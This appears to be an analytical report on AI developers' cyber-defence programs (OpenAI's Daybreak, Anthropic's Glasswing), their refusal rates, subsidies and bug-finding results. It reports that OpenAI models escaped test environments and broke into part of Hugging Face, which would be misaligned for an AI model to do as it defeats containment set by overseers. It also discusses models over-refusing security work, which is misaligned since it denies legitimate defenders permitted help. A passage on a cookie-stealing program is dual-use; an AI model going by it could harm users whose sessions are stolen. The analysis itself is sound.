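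### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, took applications from the start. Verified users had fewer restrictions, and researchers who needed fewer still could ask to join an invitation-only program. OpenAI still banned stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission. It wanted to reach defenders quickly because it expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon.

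In May OpenAI launched a broader program, Daybreak, and in June it released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model, to a limited group of trusted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that many defenders were still getting frequent refusals from the leading developers' models.

That month OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which it recommends for most defenders, provides OpenAI's general-purpose models (GPT-5.6 Sol at the time) without the outer layer of safeguards. Daybreak Red provided GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained further on security work and trained to refuse less often. OpenAI watches Red users closely, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. The company also made agreements with 16 security and consulting firms,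 including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, that let customers access its models through services they already used.

A less restricted model can cause harm even when its user is honest. OpenAI warns of deliberate misuse and also of misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Over the summer, OpenAI models escaped from internal test environments and broke into part of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. It advises Daybreak users to run the models in environments isolated from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to specify which systems a model may access.

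The newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a limited number of Red customers in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. In tests that C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas* calls independent, it stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time without prior instructions, and always did with the safety protocols switched on. The first figure is about one lapse in 1,400, which could still mean many lapses if thousands of people run the model all day. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Mythos Preview's list price.

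### What OpenAI's refusal test measures

OpenAI tested its models on advanced security requests, such as chaining several exploits together, getting around login checks and gaining higher privileges on a machine. It reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, compared with 1.5% for the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed the test to measure how often a model responds, so the results depend on refusals as well as skill, and probably much more on refusals. CyberScoop reported that Sol "succeeded" in 1.5% of the requests, which makes the gap sound like a difference in ability.

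One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, small files that can keep a person logged in to websites. A tester might use the program to show a client what a thief could take, but a thief might use it to steal the cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, while public Sol, Sol under Daybreak Blue and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber refused.

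Blue barely helped, completing 2.0% of the requests. This means Sol's own training led it to refuse almost all of them, even without the outer safeguards. The test didn't cover routine defensive work, for which Blue may be much better than the public version. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, so before August even approved researchers with a specialised model would often have needed another way to do this sort of work.

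OpenAI's other tests suggest that the two GPT-5.6 models are much closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into working exploits. Sol under Blue did better in a harder exploit test on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, with a limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600. Sol also scored higher on finding and reporting flaws in a codebase, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself.

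If the skills are that close, Red access mostly gives a defender permission to use abilities the public model already has. An attacker who got around Sol's refusals would gain much of the same ability without applying for access.

### The $1 billion commitment

In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. OpenAI gave priority to organisations that provide essential services on small security budgets, such as water systems, electric grid operators, local governments and community banks, along with nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The offer began in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

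It's unclear how much of the $1 billion will pay for training and technical help. One passage of the announcement describes the whole sum as "subsidized Daybreak access", and Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* treats it as credit toward OpenAI's own products.

OpenAI aims to have the $1 billion used within six months, by early March 2027, which requires about $167 million a month. NATO, one of the largest known users of Daybreak, has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. At GPT-6 Cyber's list price, that would cost $6 million if every token were input and $30 million if every token were output. Using the full $1 billion on time would therefore take six to 28 organisations using tokens at NATO's peak rate, or a very large number of small ones, and even more if they used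 cheaper models.

There seems to be no public record of how much of the billion has been used or who has received it. At the September announcement, OpenAI said that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using Daybreak. They joined before the subsidy existed, so these figures don't show how many have received it. Organisations apply for a subsidy through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* form, which doesn't guarantee funding or access to a model.

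OpenAI had made a much smaller offer to American water systems after a series of attacks on them. States and utilities could get up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI says teams used Daybreak to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm that they worked while the water kept running. It didn't say how many utilities took part or how much of the credits they used.

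Along with the billion, OpenAI announced a pilot for state and local governments, run with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat warnings and helps thousands of American public bodies respond to attacks. The pilot combines Daybreak access with training and hands-on help for a first group of governments and water systems. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many are in the group. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes that many utilities also need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems, a gap that the hands-on help addresses. For example, if a model flags an outdated controller on a pump, someone still has to know whether the pump can safely stop.

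A week later, OpenAI offered every level of American government half-price usage from October 2026 to December 2028 and waived its usual $15 monthly fee per user. Under OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified government body also qualifies for Daybreak Blue at half price and can apply for Red at full price. A county with $10,000 to spend would get $20,000 worth of Blue usage, but one with no AI budget would still need the subsidy. It's unclear whether OpenAI counts these discounts towards the billion.

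### The programs compared

| Program | Models beyond the public ones | Refusals | Price | Who can join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Fewer than on the public Fable models | Up to $100 million in credits, then list price | About 200 chosen organisations |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Mythos 5.1 and later | Fewer, but still blocks most attack exercises | No discount | Individuals and organisations |
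| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Same | No blocks in Anthropic's 50 test attempts | No discount | Organisations, up to 75 people each |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Same | Fewest | No discount | Organisations, up to 25 people each, after a review with the US government |
| Daybreak Blue | None | Outer safeguards removed, but the model still refuses some work | Standard, or half price for American governments | Approved individuals and organisations |
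| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, with GPT-6 Cyber for some | Fewest | Standard | Approved individuals and organisations |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Depends on the tier | Depends on the tier | $1 billion in subsidies and related help | Essential services, nonprofits and open-source maintainers |

### Who counts as a defender

Ten of Glasswing's 11 launch partners were large American companies, and the other was the Linux Foundation. Most already had large security teams, while hospitals and town water systems had to wait. Axios has called Anthropic and OpenAI "cybersecurity's kingmakers". Several partners sell security products, so early use of Mythos could also have helped them against competitors without it.

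Anthropic replies that it began with organisations whose software very many people depend on. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, the patch can protect hundreds of millions of machines, which no hospital could achieve by searching its own systems. Admitting fewer organisations also leaves fewer accounts to steal. This is a good argument for protecting code that big companies write and distribute, but it is weaker for everything else a hospital has to defend, such as old equipment, custom programs and badly configured networks, because a patch from Microsoft won't fix those.

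Anthropic reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a German grid operator that wants to test its own network with the least restricted version of Claude must pass a review involving a foreign state. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists other reasons for turning organisations away. Anthropic considers the laws they operate under and whether someone could divert their access or force them to hand it over. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

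OpenAI seems to use different criteria. It lists defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users, alongside NATO. One company could therefore treat an organisation as a defender while the other treats it as a risk. Both positions are reasonable, since an army's cyber unit may both protect its own networks and break into other people's.

In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be best placed to run this sort of work. Six months later, Anthropic still made the decisions about access itself, with the US government involved at the top tier. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

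Both companies have given many more users access since the spring. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 chosen organisations to about 200, then let any individual or organisation apply. OpenAI has given its security models to the European Union's cybersecurity agency and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure.

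The dispute is now mostly about the limits within each tier. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that Daybreak Blue's restrictions put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed. OpenAI's own figure of 2.0% supports their complaint, at least for the advanced requests on its test. These researchers can apply for Red, which accepts individuals. Anthropic's Red Team tier does not accept individuals, so a skilled independent researcher must join an organisation or work within the limits of Defense Access, whereas an attacker with a good enough open-weight model doesn't need anyone's approval.

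## How large the support is beside spending on AI development

Whether OpenAI's $1 billion for frontline defenders is material, meaning large enough to matter, depends on what it is compared with. The sum is very large beside a town water utility's budget, but OpenAI spent that much on research and development about every 19 days in 2025.

Comparing the support with the developer's own spending shows how much the company is giving up, while comparing it with the cost of defensive work shows how far the money goes. A gift of $4 million, for example, is trivial for Anthropic but would pay for about 14 grants of the size Alpha-Omega has usually made. Neither comparison shows whether a gift leads to additional work, because the recipient might have done the same work without it.

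### Research spending, revenue and capital outlay

Research and development (R&D) spending is the best comparison for the support, because it pays for making models more capable. Revenue is easier to find, but it also has to cover the cost of serving customers, and at these companies it changes very quickly. Glasswing's $100 million in credits is about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts at nearly $4.6 billion. Inshorts' *Anthropic's revenue run-rate more than triples in a year* reports a run rate (current revenue projected over a year) of $30 billion in April 2026, and the credits are 0.3% of that. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, and the credits are 0.15% of a year's revenue at that pace.

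Capital spending is also a poor guide to development spending because Anthropic mostly rents its computing, so its outlay appears as long contracts rather than owned buildings. These contracts come to about $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. But the same chips train new models and serve paying customers, and Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts.

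Until recently, outsiders had to estimate what Anthropic spent on R&D. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated from press reports that Anthropic's training costs for 2025 were $4.1 billion. Anthropic has since applied to sell shares to the public, which requires it to disclose its accounts. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and an amended version a week later. Companies are legally liable for false statements in these filings, though figures for part of a year are normally unaudited.

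Anthropic's R&D cost $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, according to an R&D World chart. This is consistent with the rest of the accounts, which leave about $11.4 billion of operating expenses for R&D and administration together after subtracting sales, marketing and the cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to computing for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Some of this computing is presumably for safety research or ordinary office work, so total R&D somewhat overstates what Anthropic spends on making models more capable.

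OpenAI's figures are older and less official. Its accounts are not public because it filed for a listing confidentially. The best figures come from audited documents that the technology writer Ed Zitron obtained. Zitron (2026) says in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the Financial Times independently verified them. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that R&D spending was $19.18 billion in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, and that $10.59 billion of the 2025 total went to Microsoft. OpenAI has probably spent more in 2026, so these figures make its support look larger relative to its spending than it is.

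### The support as a share of spending

Anthropic's main commitments in 2026 add up to $154 million at face value: $100 million in credits for Glasswing, $35 million for the Defender Advantage Fund, up to $15 million for state and local governments, and $4 million in cash. Its R&D spending in the first half of the year was equivalent to about $19.5 billion a year. The commitments equal 0.8% of that annual figure, or about three days of R&D spending, and the cash portion equals 0.02%, or less than two hours.

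Even 0.8% is probably too high for 2026 as a whole. The nine-month figures imply that Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than in the first two quarters combined. The company bought $5 billion of extra computing at short notice that quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That expense was 32 times as large as all the support it had promised to defenders. It seems very unlikely that the support slowed Anthropic's work on new models.

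Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in the first half of the year, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. At that rate, four weeks of interest would cover the full $154 million.

OpenAI's commitment is much larger. One billion dollars over six months is $2 billion a year, or about 10% of its 2025 R&D. R&D more than doubled in 2025, and if it doubles again in 2026, the share falls to about 5%. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion, and $2 billion is 5% of that. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put the run rate near $70 billion at the end of September, which lowers the share to about 3%.

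These percentages assume that OpenAI gives another billion in the following six months, which it has not promised. If it doesn't, the commitment's share of a full year's spending is half as large. It would still be far bigger than anything else in this field, and it's the only program that is arguably material to the company paying for it.

The AI Safety Fund, at roughly $10 million, is tiny by comparison. If OpenAI had paid for all of it in 2025, the fund would have taken 0.05% of the company's R&D spending that year, or less than five hours' worth.

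The table uses face values and counts each one-off commitment as a year's support, except for Daybreak's billion, which it doubles.

| Support | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four commitments, $154 million | Anthropic's R&D at its rate in the first half of 2026, $19.5 billion a year | 0.8% |
| Glasswing credits, $100 million | Same | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's cash donations, $4 million | Same | 0.02% |
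| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, $2 billion a year | OpenAI's 2025 R&D, $19.2 billion | 10% |
| OpenAI's open-source support, $17 million | Same | 0.09% |
| AI Safety Fund, $10 million from all contributors | Same | 0.05% |
| Glasswing credits, $100 million | Anthropic's April 2026 run rate, $30 billion | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's cash donations, $4 million | Same | 0.01% |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, $2 billion a year | OpenAI's run rate, $40 billion to $70 billion | 3% to 5% |

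### What a credit costs the company that gives it

Nearly all the large sums in the table are credits valued at list price. They usually cost the developer less than that, because recipients may never use some of them and the developer pays only for the computing used by the rest.

Suppose Anthropic offers $100 million in credits and recipients use half. If serving a customer costs 40% of the list price, Anthropic spends $20 million, which is $80 million less than the amount it announced.

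The 50% is a guess, as neither company appears to have published how much of its credits recipients have used. The companies' accounts give some idea of the serving cost. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, about 15% of its revenue, Tom's Hardware reports. At that rate, the same $100 million offer would cost it $7.5 million if half the credits were used. A year earlier, when serving customers took 88% of revenue, it would have cost $44 million. OpenAI's cost of revenue was 57% of its revenue in 2025, so it would spend about $290 million if half of its billion goes unused. That assumes the whole billion is credits, but OpenAI will have to pay the full cost of any trainers and engineers it sends.

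These are averages over all customers and products, so Mythos Preview may cost more or less to run than 15% of its list price. They also leave out the cost of creating the model, as Dina (2026) points out about the company's reported 80% margin in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*. I would leave out training here too, because Anthropic would have trained the model anyway and a hospital using it to scan software doesn't add to the training cost.

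Credits could plausibly cost more than this. Anthropic says in its filing that it is short of computing and has more demand from customers than it can meet. If so, it could have sold every token it gives to defenders, and the $50 million of credits that recipients use could cost it up to $50 million in lost sales. Buying more computing is expensive too, because short-term capacity costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts, as CNN Chile notes. A fair range for the cost in this example is therefore $7.5 million to $50 million, or between 0.04% and 0.26% of a year's R&D. The list price overstates the cost either way, but by much less when computing is scarce.

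### What the money can buy

A sum that is small for an AI developer can still pay for a lot of searching for vulnerabilities. At Mythos Preview's list price, $100 million buys four trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens, and a realistic search uses much more input than output.

Anthropic spends $100 million on R&D in about two days. If the model reads ten million tokens and writes one million for each candidate flaw, each candidate costs $375, of which $250 is for reading. At that rate, $100 million would produce about 267,000 candidates. Even if 99% of them were duplicates or false alarms, about 2,700 real flaws would remain.

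Some of these flaws would be ones that cheaper methods had missed. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. More of this cheaper testing might never have found it.

By a rough estimate, credits pay for about a third of the cost of finding and repairing a flaw once people's time is included. The estimate uses the earlier guesses of $100 an hour and three hours to check a candidate, and two new guesses, that half the candidates are real and that each real flaw takes ten hours to patch, test and release. One repaired flaw then requires two candidates, which cost $750 in model usage and $600 to check, plus $1,000 for the repair, for a total of $2,350.

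If recipients spent all $100 million of Glasswing's credits this way, they would also need about $213 million of people's time. This may not be a problem for Microsoft and Apple, which already employ the people. Volunteer projects would need roughly $2 in cash for every $1 in credits, but Anthropic's April announcement offered $25 in credits for every $1 in cash. Anthropic also pays outside firms to check many of its own findings, and that money is not part of the $4 million in cash.

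The guesses could easily be wrong, but only a large error would justify that ratio. If the work took people only a tenth of the time, or the model used ten times as many tokens, the right mix would be about $5 in credits for every $1 in cash. Under the original guesses, using the Defender Advantage Fund's $35 million in credits would require about $75 million of human work.

Daybreak's $1 billion has to cover a wider range of work, including advice and training, so cost per flaw is a less useful measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* suggests judging the program by whether its 2,000 approved organisations become 20,000. Split equally among 20,000 organisations, the money would come to $50,000 each. That would buy a lot of model usage for a small utility, but it's less than a security engineer costs per year, and most of it probably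 can't be spent on hiring one.

Anthropic says cybercrime might cause around $500 billion in damage a year. That total is a poor standard for judging any of these programs because it measures the harm, not the price of preventing it. It does suggest that a cheap program could be worthwhile. If Glasswing prevented one thousandth of a single year's damage, it would save $500 million, five times the list price of its credits. This calculation doesn't show whether Glasswing prevented anything close to that much.

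### What would have happened without the support

The largest Glasswing partners could have paid for the tokens themselves, so any additional work they did came from early access, which doesn't depend on the $100 million in credits. The value of the credits is therefore a poor measure of what the program did for them.

Quillpix is nearly the opposite case, because its volunteers would not have paid for a model. If they use free credits to find and fix the caption flaw, that repair would not have happened without the credits. But if they have no spare evenings, they might leave the credits unused, or use them to list flaws that nobody fixes.

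Security firms fall in between. If a firm that already spends $10,000 a month on OpenAI's models receives $10,000 in credits, it can do the same work and save the cash. It might spend that cash on another researcher's salary or take it as profit. If the firm had been using Claude, the credits might only lead it to switch to OpenAI's models.

Discounts have this problem too. A county that planned to buy $10,000 of Daybreak Blue can now get the same usage for $5,000, but its networks are no safer unless it spends the savings on security. A county that couldn't afford Daybreak at full price might start using it, and only that new use counts as additional.

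If Daybreak reached 20,000 organisations, that would show how widely it had spread, but not how many of them would have bought similar help anyway. To learn more, OpenAI could compare applicants that received the subsidy with similar ones that didn't. If it had more suitable applicants than money, it could choose recipients by lottery and count how many flaws each group repaired over the next year. None of the developers seems to have published such a comparison, so the evidence for these programs is weakest on whether they achieve anything that wouldn't have happened without them.

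### The argument that this is marketing

Critics can reasonably describe much of this support as a way to win customers. Usage fees brought in $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing*. A team that builds its security checks around free Claude credits will have to pay or rebuild them when the credits run out. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

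Anthropic could recover the cost of Glasswing's credits even if few recipients become paying customers. Suppose organisations use all $100 million of the credits, which costs Anthropic $15 million at its average serving cost. If they then pay for a tenth as much usage each year, Anthropic receives $10 million a year and keeps $8.5 million after serving costs, so it would recover the $15 million in less than two years.

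Anthropic spent $147 million on advertising in 2025, according to Digiday, and the face value of its support for defenders is close to that. The $4 million in cash is about what it would spend on federal lobbying in six months at its recent rate. It spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, lobbying on cybersecurity among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

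OpenAI's program has similar commercial benefits. The Next Web points out that the program puts OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. The company's cyber models also reach customers through more than 35 security products and services. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public, so they have reason to show investors and regulators that they take the risks seriously.

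The best reply is that a commercial motive doesn't make a repair less useful. If a free trial leads Quillpix to fix its caption flaw, the hospital is safer whatever Anthropic hoped to gain. Many companies also give away products that do good.

Some of the support would also make little sense as marketing. The Apache Software Foundation can spend its $1.5 million on anything, including a competitor's model. Two volunteers with no income are unlikely to become large customers. Anthropic refused to sell Mythos Preview to the general public in April, though many businesses would presumably have bought it. A company that can't meet existing demand has little immediate need to attract more, though it may still want customers for the computing it has ordered for later years.

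I think the motive matters mainly because it affects who gets help and for how long.

A company looking for customers will prefer organisations with budgets, give credits instead of cash, and lose interest once recipients have started paying or left. A company trying to reduce harm would put more money into projects that will never pay it anything. One way to distinguish these motives is whether recipients can spend the support on whichever model suits them best. They can do so with cash but not with credits, which by face value make up about 97% of Anthropic's $154 million.

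### The argument that developers owe this money

Another argument is that AI developers owe this support. A factory that pollutes a river should pay to clean it, because otherwise the people downstream suffer harm from which the factory's owners profited. AI developers similarly sell models that make it easier to find and exploit flaws. Anthropic says that the cost, effort and expertise required have "all dropped dramatically". The Quillpix volunteers now face more capable attackers, though they earn nothing from the models and had no say in their release.

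On the day in September when OpenAI promised the billion, it also began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety rules. The break-in at Hugging Face is a more direct example of this connection, because an OpenAI system caused the harm.

If developers owe a debt, its size should depend on the damage, not on what looks generous beside their revenue. If frontier models increased the $500 billion yearly cost of cybercrime by 1%, the increase would be $5 billion a year, which is 2.5 times the annual rate of OpenAI's commitment and 32 times Anthropic's $154 million. Nobody has established the 1% figure, and the true effect could be larger, smaller or even a reduction.

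That uncertainty is the most important objection. A factory's waste only harms the river, while a model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders. If defenders gain more than attackers, developers have caused no overall damage to pay for. Even then, the gains may not reach the people who are harmed. Microsoft might become much safer, for example, while a small hospital becomes easier to attack.

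Developers can also argue that the capabilities would have arrived without them. Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos within a year, so if Anthropic had stopped, it might have delayed attackers by only a few months. This reduces the harm that any one company adds, but it's a weak excuse for the industry as a whole. If ten factories pollute a river, each can say the river would be dirty without it, and the usual answer is to charge all ten in proportion to what they release.

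A third objection is that AI developers didn't write the flaws. The caption code in Quillpix was unsafe for fifteen years before anyone used a model to examine it, and the phone company that profits from the library never paid to have it checked. Companies that sell or depend on insecure software therefore share the responsibility. This is a good reason to split the cost, but AI developers would still owe part of it, because a flaw that nobody could find did much less harm than one that a model can find for a few hundred dollars.

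The argument applies to the form of payment as well as the amount. A factory that compensated its neighbours with vouchers for its own products would not have settled the matter, and it would look odd if the factory chose which neighbours deserved them. If developers owe money for the risks they create, they should likewise pay in cash, through a body they don't control. The joint $12.5 million grant through the Linux Foundation comes closest to this.

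Anthropic, at least, could afford to do much more. It recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation program in the third quarter of 2026, CNN Chile reports. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 5% of its shares will go to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a stake that would be worth about $48 billion at the company's $965 billion valuation in May. Neither the donation program nor the fund is a cybersecurity program, but 1% of the fund would be about $480 million, which is more than three times everything Anthropic promised defenders in 2026 and could pay for salaries.

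## What developers report from AI bug-finding

This support is useful only if it leads to flaws being fixed, and most of the figures on fixes come from the companies that provide the support. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish counts of what their models have found. Some counts cover suspected flaws that no one has checked, and others cover fixes that maintainers have accepted, so a count means little unless the reader knows which stage it describes.

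### How an AI search works

A large program is too long for a model to study closely at once, so an AI bug-finding system combines a model with ordinary software, called a harness, that splits up the work, gives the model tools and keeps records. Anthropic offers qualifying customers a harness that helps Claude map the code, start several copies of itself to search different parts, triage the results and write reports.

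For Quillpix, the made-up photo library, the map would list the parts of the code, how they call each other, and where outside data enters. Photo files often come from strangers, so the code that opens them matters more than the code that prints the version number. Anthropic also has a tool that builds a threat model, an account of what an attacker might target, to help decide where the AI model should search first.

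The model then picks a target, such as the function that reads captions, and hypothesizes that a long caption will overflow the memory reserved for it. It has to trace the caption through the rest of the program to see whether this can happen. If another function already rejects long captions, the missing length check does no harm.

Next, the system builds Quillpix in an isolated environment and tries an input that should make it fail if the hypothesis is right. Programmers can build software so that it stops at the first illegal use of memory, which gives evidence independent of the model's judgment. If the program runs normally, the model revises its guess or drops it. This works less well for flaws that don't cause a crash. If a website built on Quillpix let one user open another user's private photos, the software would appear to work normally, and the system would have to work out who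 was supposed to see each photo.

Several copies of the model may reach the same flaw by different routes, for example through the caption and through the photographer's name if the same code copies both. The system has to recognise these as one flaw, which is difficult. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of its public totals, mainly because many findings it had already reported to maintainers were duplicates of its other findings.

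The system then rates the flaw's severity, based on how easily an attacker could reach it and what they would gain. Anthropic's public records can include separate ratings of each finding from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer. These can differ, partly because maintainers know more about how people use their software. Finally, the system drafts a patch, repeats the failed test to check it, and hands everything to a person.

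OpenAI describes a similar process that runs as a continuous loop, with an added step to identify who is responsible for each problem. A project run by two volunteers hardly needs this step, but at a bank with thousands of programs, finding the person responsible for one could take longer than writing the patch. The system also records findings from each step in a shared file, so later searches can concentrate on code that has changed.

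### Fuzzing and rule-based scanning

Programmers automated the search for flaws long before they had language models. One common method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Good fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it further. Fuzzing is inexpensive to run, can continue unattended for months, and provides the input that caused each crash. A fuzzer set up to test captions would probably find the caption flaw quickly.

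Fuzzers are bad at finding flaws that need an unlikely combination of conditions. Suppose Quillpix only reads the caption if a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file, is correct. Random changes to the file will almost always make the checksum wrong, while a model that has read the code can calculate the right one. A fuzzer can also run a faulty line without exposing the flaw, because the line may fail only with particular values. That is how the faulty line in FFmpeg could pass so many automated tests. Anthropic also describes a flaw that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

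Rule-based scanners compare source code with a list of known mistakes, without running the code. One rule might flag every place where a program copies data into a fixed space without first checking the length. That rule would catch the caption flaw, but it would also flag many harmless places where the check happens elsewhere. Programmers who get mostly false alarms tend to stop reading them. Scanners also miss any kind of mistake that nobody has written a rule for.

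An AI system reads code without a fixed list of rules and tests for suspected bugs with a few chosen inputs. Each attempt costs much more than a fuzzer's, and two runs on the same code may give different results. As with fuzzing, finding nothing doesn't prove the code is safe.

### Google's Big Sleep, OSS-Fuzz and CodeMender

Google has used models both to improve fuzzing and to search for flaws directly. Its OSS-Fuzz service, which inspired Anthropic's OSS Scanner, has fuzzed open-source projects for free since 2016. Fuzzing a library requires short programs, called fuzz targets, that each pass the fuzzer's inputs to part of the library. Code that no target reaches goes untested. Google began using language models to write these targets in 2023. In November 2024 it said that the AI-written targets had led to 26 new vulnerability reports, including one for a flaw in the encryption library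 OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. The fuzzer still found the flaws, but the models let it test code it couldn't reach before.

Big Sleep searches for flaws directly. Google DeepMind built it with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In its first published success, also in November 2024, the researchers gave the model recent changes to SQLite, a database program inside most phones, and asked it to look for related problems. It found a memory flaw, which SQLite's developers fixed the day it was reported, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google then fuzzed the code for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. This test offers some comparison with another method, though it covered only one flaw, and a longer run or a better fuzz target might have found it.

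In August 2025 Google announced Big Sleep's first batch of 20 vulnerabilities, mostly in open-source software. The model found and reproduced each one without human help, and an expert reviewed the reports before Google sent them.

CodeMender, which Google DeepMind introduced in October 2025, mainly repairs flaws. In its first six months, it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, including some projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. CodeMender also changes code to prevent whole classes of flaws. For example, it added instructions to parts of the image library libwebp so that the compiler inserts length checks. The same change in Quillpix would stop a long caption from overwriting memory, even if the volunteers never learned of the flaw.

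These counts are far smaller than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, but they are also older, and Google counted bugs at a later stage, after human review. The difference is therefore a poor guide to which company has the best system.

### OpenAI's Codex Security and Patch the Planet

OpenAI introduced its own system, Aardvark, in October 2025. Aardvark builds a threat model of a project, checks each new code change against it, tries to trigger suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches. OpenAI said Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test projects. Testers can measure how many of these flaws a system misses, which they can't do when the total number of flaws is unknown, as it is in most software. But planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that experienced programmers have overlooked for years.

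When Aardvark became Codex Security in March 2026, OpenAI said the system had scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is about one critical or high-severity finding per 106 changes. These figures count findings rather than repairs, so they don't measure how much safer the customers became.

Patch the Planet, OpenAI's project with Trail of Bits, gives a better idea of how many repairs get through. According to OpenAI, the project covers 65 open-source codebases and has produced these results:

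| Step | Count | Share of previous step | Share of all issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues identified | 1,885 | | 100% |
| Patches produced | 661 | 35% | 35% |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 458 | 69% | 24% |

This averages about 29 issues and seven accepted patches per project. The 69% acceptance rate is the most encouraging figure, because maintainers decide what to accept and have little reason to favor OpenAI. Maintainers may have rejected some of the other 203 patches and not yet read the rest.

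The gap between 1,885 issues and 661 patches is harder to interpret. OpenAI describes the issues as findings that still need validation, so some will be false alarms or duplicates. One patch can also fix several issues. The fix rate for real vulnerabilities could therefore be well above 24%. OpenAI doesn't give the severity of the issues, and the patch count doesn't separate fixes for serious vulnerabilities from fixes for minor ones.

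### Anthropic's scan of open-source projects

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. By 22 May 2026 it had used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Anthropic reported how far the findings had got:

| Step | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% of candidates |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
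| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 | Includes some unchecked findings |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

The reviewers, who mostly worked for six outside security firms, rejected 165 of the 1,752 findings as not real and judged another 493 to be real but less serious than Mythos Preview had rated them. The model was therefore much better at identifying real flaws than at rating their severity.

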